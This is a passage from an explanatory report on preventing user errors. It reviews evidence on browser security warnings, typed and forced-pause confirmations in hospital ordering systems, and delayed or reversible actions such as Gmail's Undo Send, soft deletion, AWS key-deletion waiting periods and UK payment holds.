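In five of the six cases, people turned back most of the time. The figure for SSL warnings in Firefox is less reliable than the others because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings in test versions of the browser. These people were browsing as usual, and they heeded warnings much more often than participants in earlier laboratory studies. In one well-known experiment, participants clicked through 55 to 100 per cent of SSL warnings. When other researchers repeated that experiment, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

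Platt's claim that confirmation prompts are completely ineffective can't be extended to every dialog that interrupts people. Some people changed a setting while bypassing a warning. In Firefox, a second dialog had a box, ticked by default, for remembering the exception permanently, and people unticked it about a fifth of the time.

The same records contain signs of habituation. The most common SSL error in Chrome, at 56 per cent of SSL warnings, was a certificate (a website's proof of identity) from an issuer the browser didn't trust. People clicked through 82 per cent of these warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18 per cent of SSL warnings, and people clicked through 57 per cent of those, half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt take this as evidence of warning fatigue, since people clicked through the more common warning faster and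 at a higher rate.

They also suggest that an expired certificate is surprising on a site that worked yesterday, while a site with an untrusted issuer has always produced the warning. Both explanations may be true, and the records can't separate them.

### False alarms and reasonable choices

People heeded malware warnings much more than Chrome's SSL warnings, probably in part because the malware warnings were nearly always right. Both browsers based them on Google's list of dangerous sites, which had very few errors. An SSL warning could mean an attack, but it could also mean that someone had set up a server badly or forgotten to renew a certificate. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier finding that such misconfigurations triggered false warnings on 20 per cent of the thousand most popular SSL sites.

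Click-through rates don't measure how often people make mistakes, because someone who knows that a site is harmless may be right to click through. Akhawe and Felt describe a person who leaves one site after an SSL warning but visits a second site nine times despite its warning. Firefox normally remembered that the person had accepted the second site, so they would see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50 per cent. Chrome did not remember such choices in 2013, so the same person would see ten warnings and click through nine, a rate of 90 per cent. Their behaviour, and any risk they took, would be the same in both browsers.

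Chrome's clickthrough rate also excludes some of the warnings that people would have been most likely to heed. Chrome didn't let people click through SSL errors on certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, and Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that people could bypass. They estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point difference between the two browsers.

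People also seem to have been weighing up what they saw when malware warnings appeared. Chrome's weekly click-through rate for these warnings varied between 11 and 25 per cent, while Firefox's hardly changed. Akhawe and Felt think this is because Chrome displayed a warning even when a well-known site had merely loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Chrome users may have read the warning but, perhaps wrongly, trusted the familiar site more.

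Of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds, which leaves little time to read a paragraph about certificates. The same share of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. A regular visitor to a misconfigured site may need only a glance at the warning, but some of the quick clicks were probably automatic.

How often people see the warnings probably matters too. Participants in the scanner saw 160 warnings a day and those in the app experiment saw about five, while most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one SSL warning a month. In a 2018 review of earlier work, Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in its message to about a third.

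### Redesigning Chrome's warning

Differences in design explain some of the 37-point gap in click-through rates between Chrome and Firefox. In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed a copy of Firefox's warning to a random sample of Chrome users (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). The click-through rate was 56 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Chrome's own warning. The copy left out Firefox's extra dialog. After allowing for this, they attributed 12 to 20 of the 37 points to design.

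Adding a picture of a policeman had no useful effect, and adding one of a criminal lowered click-through by less than two percentage points. A simple extra click also deterred few people, since 98 per cent of those who made the first click also made the second. Trials of harder steps, such as retyping and forced delays, better test whether requiring effort helps.

Google then completely redesigned the warning, with shorter, simpler text and a bright blue button for going back. To continue to the site, people first had to click a plain link marked "Advanced". In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues separated the effect of the text from that of the design by testing four versions of the warning on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. The table gives the share of warnings that people heeded.

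| Text | Design | Heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, on grey | 58.3% |
| New | New, on yellow | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the design. When Google released the grey version of the warning to everyone in August 2014, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37 to 62 per cent. Several months later it was 61 per cent, across 26.5 million warnings. If the improvement had come mainly from novelty, it should have faded by then, but most people saw the warning no more than once a month, so they had few chances to get used to it.

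The new warning persuaded people but taught them little. In a survey, 49 per cent of people who read the new text correctly said that a hacker might read their email, compared with 38 per cent for the old text. With only two possible answers, guessing would have done about as well as reading the new text. Felt and colleagues had wanted people to understand the warning and saw getting them to heed it as second best. They also acknowledge that some people may not have found out how to get past the warning, although they had seen no complaints about this.

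More recent evidence from cookie banners, which ask people to let websites track them, also suggests that people tend to take the easy option. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a field experiment, found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banner did not push them either way. When one option took extra clicks to reach, people shifted towards the easier ones. Some people who accept everything may not mind being tracked, so this isn't clear evidence of inattention either.

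### From security warnings to confirmation dialogs

Nearly everyone who sees a confirmation dialog should go ahead, so a click-through rate of 98 per cent could be perfect. The same rate could be disastrous for a malware warning, which gives people new information that should make nearly all of them turn back.

Chrome's success is hard to copy. Google could steer everyone away from a suspicious site because turning back was the safer choice for almost anyone who was unsure. Most deletions are correct, so a dialog that steered everyone towards Cancel would mostly get in the way. A better dialog would have to help people spot the few mistaken deletions, which requires attention and understanding, and Google's redesign improved understanding only slightly.

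Habit also works differently when people have given the command themselves. In *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues asked 19 people to choose which of two labels matched a picture, which is like choosing between two buttons in a dialog. The labels' positions were random at first, then fixed for 80 trials, then random again.

With fixed positions, the average response time fell from 1,158 to 722 milliseconds and accuracy rose from 93.8 to 97.6 per cent. When the positions became random again, people lost the whole benefit of the habit they had formed. Their response time rose to 1,184 milliseconds and accuracy fell to 92.4 per cent.

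This habit improved accuracy because each picture reliably predicted the right answer. A deletion dialog gives no such cue, because it looks almost the same for the right file and the wrong one. A designer could move the buttons around to break the habit, but people would answer more slowly every time, and some would press the wrong button after a correct command. Changing the colour or adding a symbol should cause less delay and fewer of these errors. But Vance and colleagues tested such changes on warnings about unfamiliar apps, not on dialogs where people confirm their own commands.

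The findings on attention probably carry over to confirmation dialogs, because they depend more on repetition and on how similar the boxes look than on whether a box is about security. The score box in the Batman experiment was a routine notification that people had to dismiss to continue their task, much like a confirmation dialog.

A value for d is harder to get from these studies. Students who saw the fixed design in the app experiment still caught 55 per cent of the risky apps after about 70 warnings, far above the roughly 8 per cent at which a prompt broke even in the model of an irreversible action. But those students had studied a list of what to look for, and more than a third of their warnings contained something on it. Someone who picks the wrong file once in a hundred deletions has much less reason to keep checking.

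A 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues also describe, may be a better guide to routine dialogs. After seeing the same dialog many times in quick succession, only 14 per cent of people immediately noticed that its message had changed. Neither experiment measured how often people catch their own mistaken commands, but for a dialog that follows every deletion, that rate is probably closer to 14 per cent than to 55.

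## Does making confirmation harder catch more errors?

Typing a confirmation takes longer than clicking one, but the best evidence that it helps people catch more errors comes from hospitals. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned clinicians to order drugs and tests with no prompt, a one-click prompt, or a prompt that required typing. Compared with no prompt, the one-click prompt reduced the odds of an order for the wrong patient by 16 per cent, and the typed prompt reduced them by about 40 per cent.

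### One click or three details

The trial ran in four hospitals from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports 3,281,544 orders.

Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the two prompts. The one-click prompt showed clinicians the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and they had to click to verify the patient before continuing. The typed prompt required clinicians to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen.

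Compared with no prompt, the odds ratio was 0.84 for the click (95 per cent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98) and 0.60 for the typing (0.50 to 0.71). Columbia University gives the reduction from typing as 41 per cent rather than 40, presumably because it used an unrounded figure. The intervals don't overlap, so typing almost certainly did better than clicking. The click had more effect than Platt would have predicted, but its interval is consistent with a reduction of only 2 per cent.

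Both prompts drew attention to nearly the same facts, so typing must have helped through the effort it took or the extra time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that the extra time was 6.6 seconds a session. The trial can't separate the effect of effort from that of time.

Typing a patient's details can also catch errors caused by interruptions. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports that interruptions led to more than 80 per cent of the wrong-patient orders in Adelman's study, while only 10 per cent came from picking the wrong name in a list. A clinician who returns from an interruption may have one patient in mind and another's record on the screen. If she types the initials of the patient she is thinking of, they won't match the record, just as "test-db" didn't match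 "prod-db".

The prompts also avoided part of Norman's objection to the timing of confirmation, because these clinicians had to identify the patient before ordering anything. A box that appears after someone presses Delete might well catch fewer errors.

### Counting the orders that people take back

Adelman and colleagues developed the "retract-and-reorder" measure, which later hospital studies also used. It counts orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and promptly re-enters for another patient, and it finds far more errors than people report. According to Columbia University, the estimate from voluntary reports had been about 9 wrong-patient orders a year at the average hospital, while the new measure gave a total of 5,246 for 2009 across the four hospitals in the study.

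But the measure leaves out errors that nobody noticed. So the trial shows that typing prevents errors people would have undone within minutes, but not how many unnoticed errors it prevents.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* argues that both kinds of error have the same causes, so preventing one should prevent the other. That is plausible when the cause is an interruption. But clinicians who are alert enough to notice an error a minute later may also be the most likely to notice it at the prompt, in which case the prompt would be less effective against the errors that matter most.

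In *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023) examined 293,039 orders for scans that use radiation, placed in one health system in 2019. They found 148 retracted orders and three cases in which the wrong patient received radiation. Because the serious cases were so rare, a trial that counted only those would have to be very large, which is a good reason to count retractions instead.

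These figures also suggest a very high value for q, the chance that someone notices an error and reverses it in time. If the 151 cases were all the errors, clinicians reversed 98 per cent of them. The true share is probably lower, because the three serious cases are only those the hospitals reported to New York State. An error that a nurse or radiographer stopped half an hour later would appear in neither count.

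### A forced pause

In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a prompt that required no typing. In five emergency departments in New York City, a box showing the patient's full name, birth date and record number appeared at the start of every ordering session, and users could not close it for the first 2.5 seconds.

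Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. The study wasn't randomized, but the drop remained when Green and colleagues used hospital inpatients as a comparison group.

After two years the rate was still 24.8 per cent below its starting point. This is surprising because students in the app experiment by Vance and colleagues became much less careful within three weeks. The pause may have kept working because clinicians can't skip it, however used to it they are, and have little to look at during it except the name. Staff turnover may also have helped, since resident doctors, who move on after training, placed about half the orders, according to The Hospitalist. Other changes in the departments could also have lowered the rate over the two years.

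Clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the box. Because errors are rare, preventing one retracted order took roughly 1,300 boxes, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time. Each clinician spent about two minutes a shift on the boxes. Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues found about 50 retractions for every serious error in orders for scans. If that ratio held in emergency departments, and the pause prevented both equally well, preventing one serious error would take about 75 hours. A hospital might gladly spend that much time to avoid an injury, but many wrong-patient orders would injure nobody.

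The pause may have caught many more errors than the fall in retractions suggests. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians in Green's study backed out of about 1 session in 200 because they had the wrong patient. At that rate, the 1,300 boxes shown for each retraction prevented would produce six or seven such exits. Most of those clinicians might have noticed the mistake before placing the order anyway, in which case the box made little difference. But if they would not have noticed within ten minutes, the box prevented far more errors than the 30 per cent fall implies.

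The same puzzle appears in results for a different set of alerts at health systems in Chicago and New York (AHRQ, 2022). With the alerts, orders that clinicians abandoned before signing and then entered for another patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000, but retractions changed only slightly.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes a smaller test of typing at St. Barnabas Hospital in New York, where clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth at the start of each session. Over eight weeks, near misses in the emergency department fell by 35 per cent, to about four a week. That is about 32 near misses instead of the 49 expected at the old rate, so chance could account for some of the difference, and the department had no control group. But the department's share of the hospital's near misses fell from 37 to 19 per cent, more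 than a 35 per cent drop alone would cause. Near misses elsewhere in the hospital must have risen, so the improvement wasn't part of a general decline.

Typing added 6.2 seconds to a session at first, and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better. Staff said they often realised they had the wrong patient before typing anything. If so, part of the benefit came from being stopped at the right moment, and a pause alone might provide much of it. Salmasian and colleagues and Rzewnicki and colleagues studied patient photographs, which don't add even that delay.

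### Copying out the message

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, compared several kinds of effort. They paid people online to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. One field showed how many dialogs they had answered so far, which they didn't need to know, and only the "Yes" button worked. Halfway through, for most groups, the field changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The table gives the share of people who pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared.

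| What people had to do before pressing "Yes" | Pressed "No" at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Nothing, but the field was yellow on black | 15% |
| Wait while a highlight moved to the field | 59% |
| Wait for the highlight and then for the text to reappear | 56% |
| Move the mouse across the field | 58% |
| Retype the field | 74% |

Bright colours made almost no difference to how many people pressed "No" when the message changed. Having to wait a few seconds or move the mouse raised the share to nearly 60 per cent, and retyping added about 15 points more. People with the plain dialog answered it many more times than the others before the message changed, because nothing slowed them down. The extra repetitions don't explain the gap, though, because 13 per cent pressed "No" in another group who saw the change after only 22 plain dialogs.

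The slow dialogs were annoying, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that this gave people a stronger reason to try the "No" button. Even so, about a quarter of those who had to retype the field proceeded despite the instruction the first time, although they must have copied it out to do so. People can evidently type a sentence without acting on it, as Aza Raskin suspected of Guild Wars players.

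All these people had seen the dialog many times, so the experiment couldn't show how much repetition had reduced their attention. In 2014, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it with groups who had seen the dialog less often (*Harder to Ignore?*). After more repetition, fewer people responded to the change in the plain dialog and in some of the designs that slowed people down. Repetition made no difference in the two designs that made people interact with the text. This is a better result than Vance and colleagues got from changing a warning's appearance, which only slowed the decline, but the 2014 sessions lasted minutes rather than weeks.

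People can notice the text in a dialog and still make the wrong decision. In another of the 2013 experiments, people thought they were reviewing online games, and one game seemed to need a plug-in from Microsoft. For some of them, the installation dialog named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". Of the 96 people who saw that name and had to retype it before installing, 31 installed the software anyway. Afterwards, 23 of the 31 could pick the fake name out of a list, while the other eight couldn't, even though they had typed it.

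In earlier pilot tests, people who noticed the odd name but installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Installing it for that reason is a mistake rather than a slip, so retyping would not correct it.

Effort also puts people off harmless actions. In a further experiment, a game requested either a website cookie or access to every file on the computer. Making people retype the request, rather than just answer a plain dialog, cut the share who granted access to all their files from 51 to 7 per cent, but it also cut the share who allowed the cookie from 57 to 23 per cent. The groups who retyped had only about 30 people each, so these figures are rough. Lengthening a forced wait from five seconds to ten reduced acceptance of the harmless request about as much as the dangerous one, apparently because people gave up rather than thought harder.

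### An alert that doctors could hardly get past

Deterring people from an action does harm when the action is urgent. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial, published in 2010, of an alert against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. The alert displayed a message that the system could not process the order. To get past it, clinicians had to phone a pharmacist or record that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

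Nearly 2,000 clinicians in two Pennsylvania hospitals took part. Half got the alert, and the others got the usual phone call from a pharmacist. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 per cent of the alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the comparison group. The alert was very effective at changing what clinicians did, although the effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

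The hospitals' ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it first questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. After six months it stopped the trial because of what had happened to four patients:

- one got the antibiotic three days late;
- a critically ill patient didn't get it at all, though it was needed to prevent an infection;
- two got their warfarin late, by one day and by three.

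The alerts involved only 52 patients, so about 1 in 13 had necessary treatment delayed or left out. Strom and Schinnar report that the records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. They also say it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, since nobody had checked how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. Delaying a drug that a patient needs is itself an error, and one that nobody can undo, although comparisons of confirmation and undo usually treat stopping as the safe choice.

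A milder requirement in the same hospitals had no measurable benefit. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. According to Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, prescribers had to pause and enter a reason for overriding it. They dropped the order after 25 per cent of these alerts, compared with 28 per cent of ordinary alerts that required no response.

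Entering a patient's initials worked where entering a reason failed because the two tasks make people think about different things. The initials can fail to match, which alerts the clinician to a possible error. A doctor who has to give a reason for an order is already defending it, and the software cannot check whether the reason is good. Many of the doctors may also have had good reasons.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom says hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", in cases where no exception could be right, such as prescribing isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

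Where exceptions are common, making an alert more accurate may help more than making it harder to dismiss. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024) tried alerts for two newer blood thinners, whose correct dose depends on the patient's kidney function and other drugs. An alert appeared only when a prescription departed from the drug's official instructions. It showed the problem for that patient and let the doctor switch to a corrected order in the same window.

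Doctors changed or cancelled the prescription in 83 of 243 cases (34 per cent), and made 53 of the changes inside the alert. Missing data had caused a false alarm in 16 cases. All the doctors in this pilot study got some version of the alert, so the study can't show how many would have corrected the dose without one. The 34 per cent is well below the 57 per cent with the nearly unavoidable alert. But these doctors could always go ahead with the prescription, and the alert gave them a fact they may not have had, which someone making a mistake needs.

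### From patients to databases

None of the participants in these studies was deleting a database or a repository. The closest equivalents to typing a repository's name on GitHub are the hospital trial and Bravo-Lillo's retyped field, and only the hospital trial involved real work or serious consequences. Still, using the hospital figures to estimate d, the chance that a prompt stops an error, is better than guessing.

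Suppose that typing a database's name takes 6.6 seconds and stops 40 per cent of errors, and that one deletion in 100 is an error. If nobody can reverse the deletion, typing the name is worthwhile once an error sets people back more than about half an hour. At the emergency departments' rate of 2 errors in 1,000, the threshold is a little over two hours. Losing a company's live orders would set it back far more than either. Typing also meets the earlier model's condition, that 10 seconds of typing must raise d from 14 to about 34 per cent to be worth more than a 3-second click. In the hospital trial, d was 16 per cent for the click and 40 per cent for typing.

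The time it takes is therefore a weak objection to typed confirmation for rare, irreversible deletions. The stronger objection is that 60 errors in 100 would still get through, and the real number could be higher. The hospital figure is for picking the wrong patient, so it doesn't cover an engineer who selects the right database but is wrong about what is in it. It also doesn't cover an engineer who pastes the name instead of typing it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues disabled pasting in their experiments because they expected people to use it to avoid reading.

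## Delaying an action so that it can be cancelled

Even a typed confirmation lets many errors through. If the action is irreversible, software can often wait before carrying it out, so that errors can still be caught. It accepts the command, holds it for a grace period, and then executes it unless someone cancels. Programmers call this deferred execution. To the user it looks like undo, even for an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

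A delayed action also goes ahead if people do nothing, whereas one awaiting confirmation does not. In a UXmatters column, an interface designer describes trying both. At first, tapping Remove in a list replaced the item's row with a small confirmation, but some people moved on without answering it, so the item was never removed. He then had the software mark the item as deleted and show an Undo button. The software erased marked items only when the user left the page, so people who were sure had nothing more to do.

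### From request to final step

Gmail's Undo Send works in a similar way. Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, announced it for Google after one of his own emails had gone to "the wrong Larry". A message passes through up to three of these states:

- Requested: the sender presses Send.
- Pending: Gmail holds the message and displays an Undo link.
- Cancelled: the sender clicks the link in time, and Gmail reopens the message for editing.
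- Carried out: the time runs out and Gmail sends the message, which it can't then pull back.

If the sender clicks Undo just as the delay ends, the software must determine whether the click or the sending came first, and correctly tell the sender whether the message was cancelled or sent. Someone who wrongly thinks they stopped a message won't write to apologise for it.

The final step can follow an event instead of a timer. In the UXmatters design, it happens when the user leaves the page. According to the University of Michigan's *Dropbox*, deleted files at the university stay in the trash until someone permanently erases them, or until their owner leaves and the university deletes the account. Files in the trash don't count towards the storage limit, which removes one reason for emptying it.

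Designers also have to decide what happens if the system crashes while an action is pending, and these two designs do opposite things. If the browser crashes, Gmail still sends the message. In the UXmatters design, a crash wipes out the deletion marks, so the items survive. Both choices seem right for their purpose. Most emails are correct, and a sender who thinks a message has gone is unlikely to check, so an unsent one could go unnoticed for days. An undeleted item reappears in the list, where the user can delete it again. (A lost connection can also affect the cancellation. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* warns that the feature may not work when there are connection problems.)

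Who may cancel an action matters most when an intruder gave the command. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on preventing data loss, explains that people who hijack an account commonly delete the owner's data before using the account for spam. A hijacker could empty the trash too, so Google keeps the data for a while after that, and authorised support staff can restore it. In this method, called soft deletion, the software marks data as deleted, hides it from ordinary users, and destroys it after a delay, commonly 15, 30, 45 or 60 days.

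The delay doesn't protect data from code that bypasses it. Google's worst sudden deletions happened when programmers wrote deletion code for systems they didn't know well. Google therefore recommends building soft deletion into the storage system, where new code is less likely to bypass it.

In the table, the Gmail sending periods come from Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, the Drive periods from Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, the key periods from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the payment limit from HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*.

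| Action | Window | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email in Gmail | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds | The sender |
| Deleting an email in Gmail | 30 days | The account's owner |
| Emptying the trash in an organization's Google Drive | 25 days | An administrator |
| Deleting a Drive user's account | 20 days, for the files | An administrator |
| Deleting an encryption key at AWS | 7 to 30 days | An authorised user |
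| Making a payment that a UK bank suspects is the result of fraud | Up to four business days | The bank |

### When people notice

A grace period helps only if someone notices the error before the period ends. Someone who emails a salary list to the wrong Larry may notice the recipient's surname as the message leaves the screen, and a few seconds are then enough to cancel it.

A trash folder has to keep a periodically used file for longer than the longest gap between its uses, with some time left over for recovery. Google warns that restoring a large amount of Drive data can take several days. Suppose a bookkeeper deletes a ledger on 30 June and next needs it on 31 July, when she closes the month's accounts. A folder that keeps files for 30 days would have erased it the day before, but with a 45-day window she could still recover it.

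Leggett thought a five-second delay would catch most regrettable emails. He gave no figures, but said Undo Send had saved him several times. His announcement also mentions messages he regretted the next morning, which Undo Send would not catch at any setting. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* still gives five seconds as the default.

A longer delay could easily be worthwhile. For example, if one email in 200 contained an error that took an hour to sort out, errors would take up an average of 18 seconds per email. If waiting 30 seconds instead of five let senders catch another 10 per cent of these errors, it would save an average of 1.8 seconds per email. The extra delay does almost no harm when nobody is waiting for the message.

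Hospital records give a better idea of how quickly people notice errors. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* describes an analysis of orders that clinicians cancelled within 12 hours, more than half of them in the first 30 minutes. Not every cancelled order was an error, but an earlier study by Koppel and colleagues found that 66 per cent of medication orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors, and that orders cancelled later were much less likely to be. So clinicians seem to notice many of these errors within half an hour. The figures don't show how many they notice within five seconds, or how many they never notice.

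Google reports that people detect or report the majority of account hijackings and data problems within 60 days, and concludes that the case for keeping deleted data longer may not be strong. But a large minority could take longer to surface, and three of the four common delays are shorter than 60 days. The hardest of 19 data recoveries that Google studied at the company involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released.

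People sometimes regret an action only later, because circumstances have changed. *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy (2020)* surveyed 191 people about removing their own posts from social media. By their own estimates, 35 per cent of deletions came more than a week after posting, a larger share than for any shorter interval. Many of the posts had become out of date. Delaying them by a minute, or even a day, wouldn't have helped, because nothing was wrong with them yet.

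### A key that stops working first

AWS stores encryption keys for its customers, and once it deletes a key, the data encrypted with that key are usually unrecoverable. It therefore waits between 7 and 30 days before deleting a key, so that people can notice mistakes. Customers choose the length of the wait, which is 30 days by default. AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* explains that administrators can further restrict the periods other people may choose.

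While the deletion is pending, nobody can use the key. A program that needs it fails, much as it would after the real deletion, but someone can still cancel the deletion and get the key back. Customers can also set an alarm that goes off when a person or program tries to use the key. If the key worked normally until the last day, there would be no such warning.

Before the wait begins, AWS also shows the customer the date each key was last used and warns how many of the selected keys were used recently. HTTPie's maintainer wanted GitHub's dialog to include this kind of information.

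Even so, the error may stay hidden. A key often protects other keys, which encrypt the data. A service that has already unlocked one of those may keep working until it needs the original key again. A company might also need a key only for an annual audit, so 30 days will probably pass without any failure. Huawei Cloud lets customers choose a delay of up to 1,096 days, or three years, according to *Why Cannot I Delete a CMK Immediately?*, which would be long enough to cover an annual task. AWS recommends that anyone who is unsure disable the key instead, which blocks its use in the same way but sets no deadline for turning it back on.

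The wait reveals least about whether a key is still in use when the key is one of a pair. Outsiders can encrypt messages with the public key, but only the private key that AWS holds can decrypt them. Because the public key works outside AWS, outsiders can keep using it during the wait and after the deletion without getting an error message. AWS can't detect this use, so its alarm doesn't go off. If nobody cancels the deletion, no one will be able to read those messages.

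### Telling someone who can judge

A delay is useless if nobody knows that an action is pending. Slashdot's *Google Cloud Explains How It Accidentally Deleted a Customer Account* (2024) quotes Google's account of the incident. Someone had left a setting blank, so a customer's private cloud was set to be deleted automatically after a fixed term. There was time to stop the deletion, but Google called this consequence of the blank setting "unintended and then unknown". A reader complained that there had been no warning before the term ended.

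The notice also has to reach someone who can tell whether the action is right. An administrator who learns that a key with a meaningless name will be deleted in seven days may not know what it protects, and will probably let the deletion proceed. Notifying only the person who gave the command does not help much either, if they still hold the false belief that led to it.

British banks have this problem with authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a payment. The victim has made a mistake rather than a slip, and may not find out for a long time. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that, of the scams from April to December 2023 that victims had reported by the time banks supplied the data, 84 per cent were reported within three months. By value, 80 per cent were reported within six months.

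People who put money into a fake investment may believe in it for months or years, while buyers usually notice quickly when goods never arrive. A claims company told Frontier Economics that many of its investment cases took 18 months or longer to report. Frontier Economics notes that victims must report a scam within 13 months to qualify for mandatory reimbursement, so some may discover the fraud too late even for that.

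Since 30 October 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If the payment order arrives on a Monday, the bank must have those grounds by the end of Tuesday. By then it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything the payer needs to do. The delay can last until the end of Friday.

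Four business days is far too short for most victims to discover a scam by themselves. The regulations therefore allow the delay only so that the bank can contact the payer or someone else who may know more. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, says the notice should explain the risks and the grounds for suspicion, unless that would be unlawful. It adds that banks will probably need staff whom customers can speak to. The bank can then tell a payer who trusts the fraudster something they didn't know, such as that other people have reported the same investment firm.

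Some fraud victims will still not believe that they are being deceived. Firms told the FCA that if one bank refuses a payment, the victim may make it through another, and the FCA confirmed that banks may try to talk people out of this. Cancelling a payment stops a slip for good, but someone acting on a mistaken belief may repeat the command.

There is little evidence yet on how well these delays work. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams over the UK's main instant payment system was 21 per cent lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But it was evaluating other measures, chiefly a requirement to reimburse victims, which came into force about three weeks before the rules on delays, so the fall isn't evidence of what the delays achieved. Banks also supplied no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate.

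### The costs of waiting

Gmail's delay is optional and very short, which limits the nuisance when an email is urgent. A bank that has to make enquiries needs a longer delay. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that holding business payments can disrupt payroll, supply chains and property deals.

Holding every payment would also make no sense. In the year after October 2024, people lost about £116 to scams for every £1 million they sent through the instant payment system, counting scams reported within six months. Delaying every payment would hold up more than £8,600 for each pound stolen. The law avoids this by requiring banks to have grounds for suspicion before they delay a payment, and the FCA adds that an unusual payment isn't necessarily a suspicious one. Banks must also release a payment as soon as they establish that it should go ahead.

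A bank that delays a payment on suspicion owes the customer any charges and interest that the delay causes, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. The FCA reads this narrowly, so it covers a late fee on a credit card, for example, but not the profit from an investment that the customer couldn't make in time. The rule gives banks some reason not to hold payments carelessly, though customers still bear larger losses such as this.

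A pending action can also make whatever it affects unavailable. The payer's money stays in the account and earns interest, but the payer can't spend it. A company that schedules the wrong key for deletion may suffer an outage until someone cancels. The outage lets the company discover the mistake before the key is deleted, and it usually does much less harm than losing the data would.

Delaying the permanent deletion of data takes up storage and creates a privacy risk. Google warns that a long delay is expensive in systems where most data are short-lived, because the system has to keep large amounts of data that nobody wants. A long delay is also impractical where a company has promised to destroy deleted data within a reasonable time. Hiding deleted files from everyone except authorised staff reduces the privacy risk without removing it.

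Finally, people may mistake a pending action for a finished or cancelled one. Gmail displays "Message sent" while it is still holding the message, which does little harm because the wait is so short. Confusion over payments can be expensive. Firms warned the FCA that a shop which hasn't received a customer's money may assume the order is cancelled and keep the goods, although the payment could still arrive days later. The FCA did not require banks to tell companies that start such payments on a customer's behalf about the delay. AWS labels a key "Pending deletion", displays its deletion date, and advises users to check the time zone.

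## Building systems whose changes can be reversed

Once a grace period ends, people can undo an action only if the system has a command that reverses it or a copy of the earlier state. Programmers have to provide for this in advance. A list of recent commands is enough for one person editing a document, but undo is much harder to build when many people and programs change the same data.

### Commands and their inverses

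The simplest form of undo keeps an ordered list of the user's commands, along with whatever the program needs to reverse each one. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, give the example of deleting the tenth character in a text. To reverse that, the editor has to save both the character and its position.

Suppose someone makes three changes to a budget:

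| Command | What the program saves | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Change travel from 300 to 350 | The old value, 300 | Set travel to 300 |
| Delete the training row | The row and its position | Put the row back |
| Sort the rows by amount | The old order | Restore the old order |

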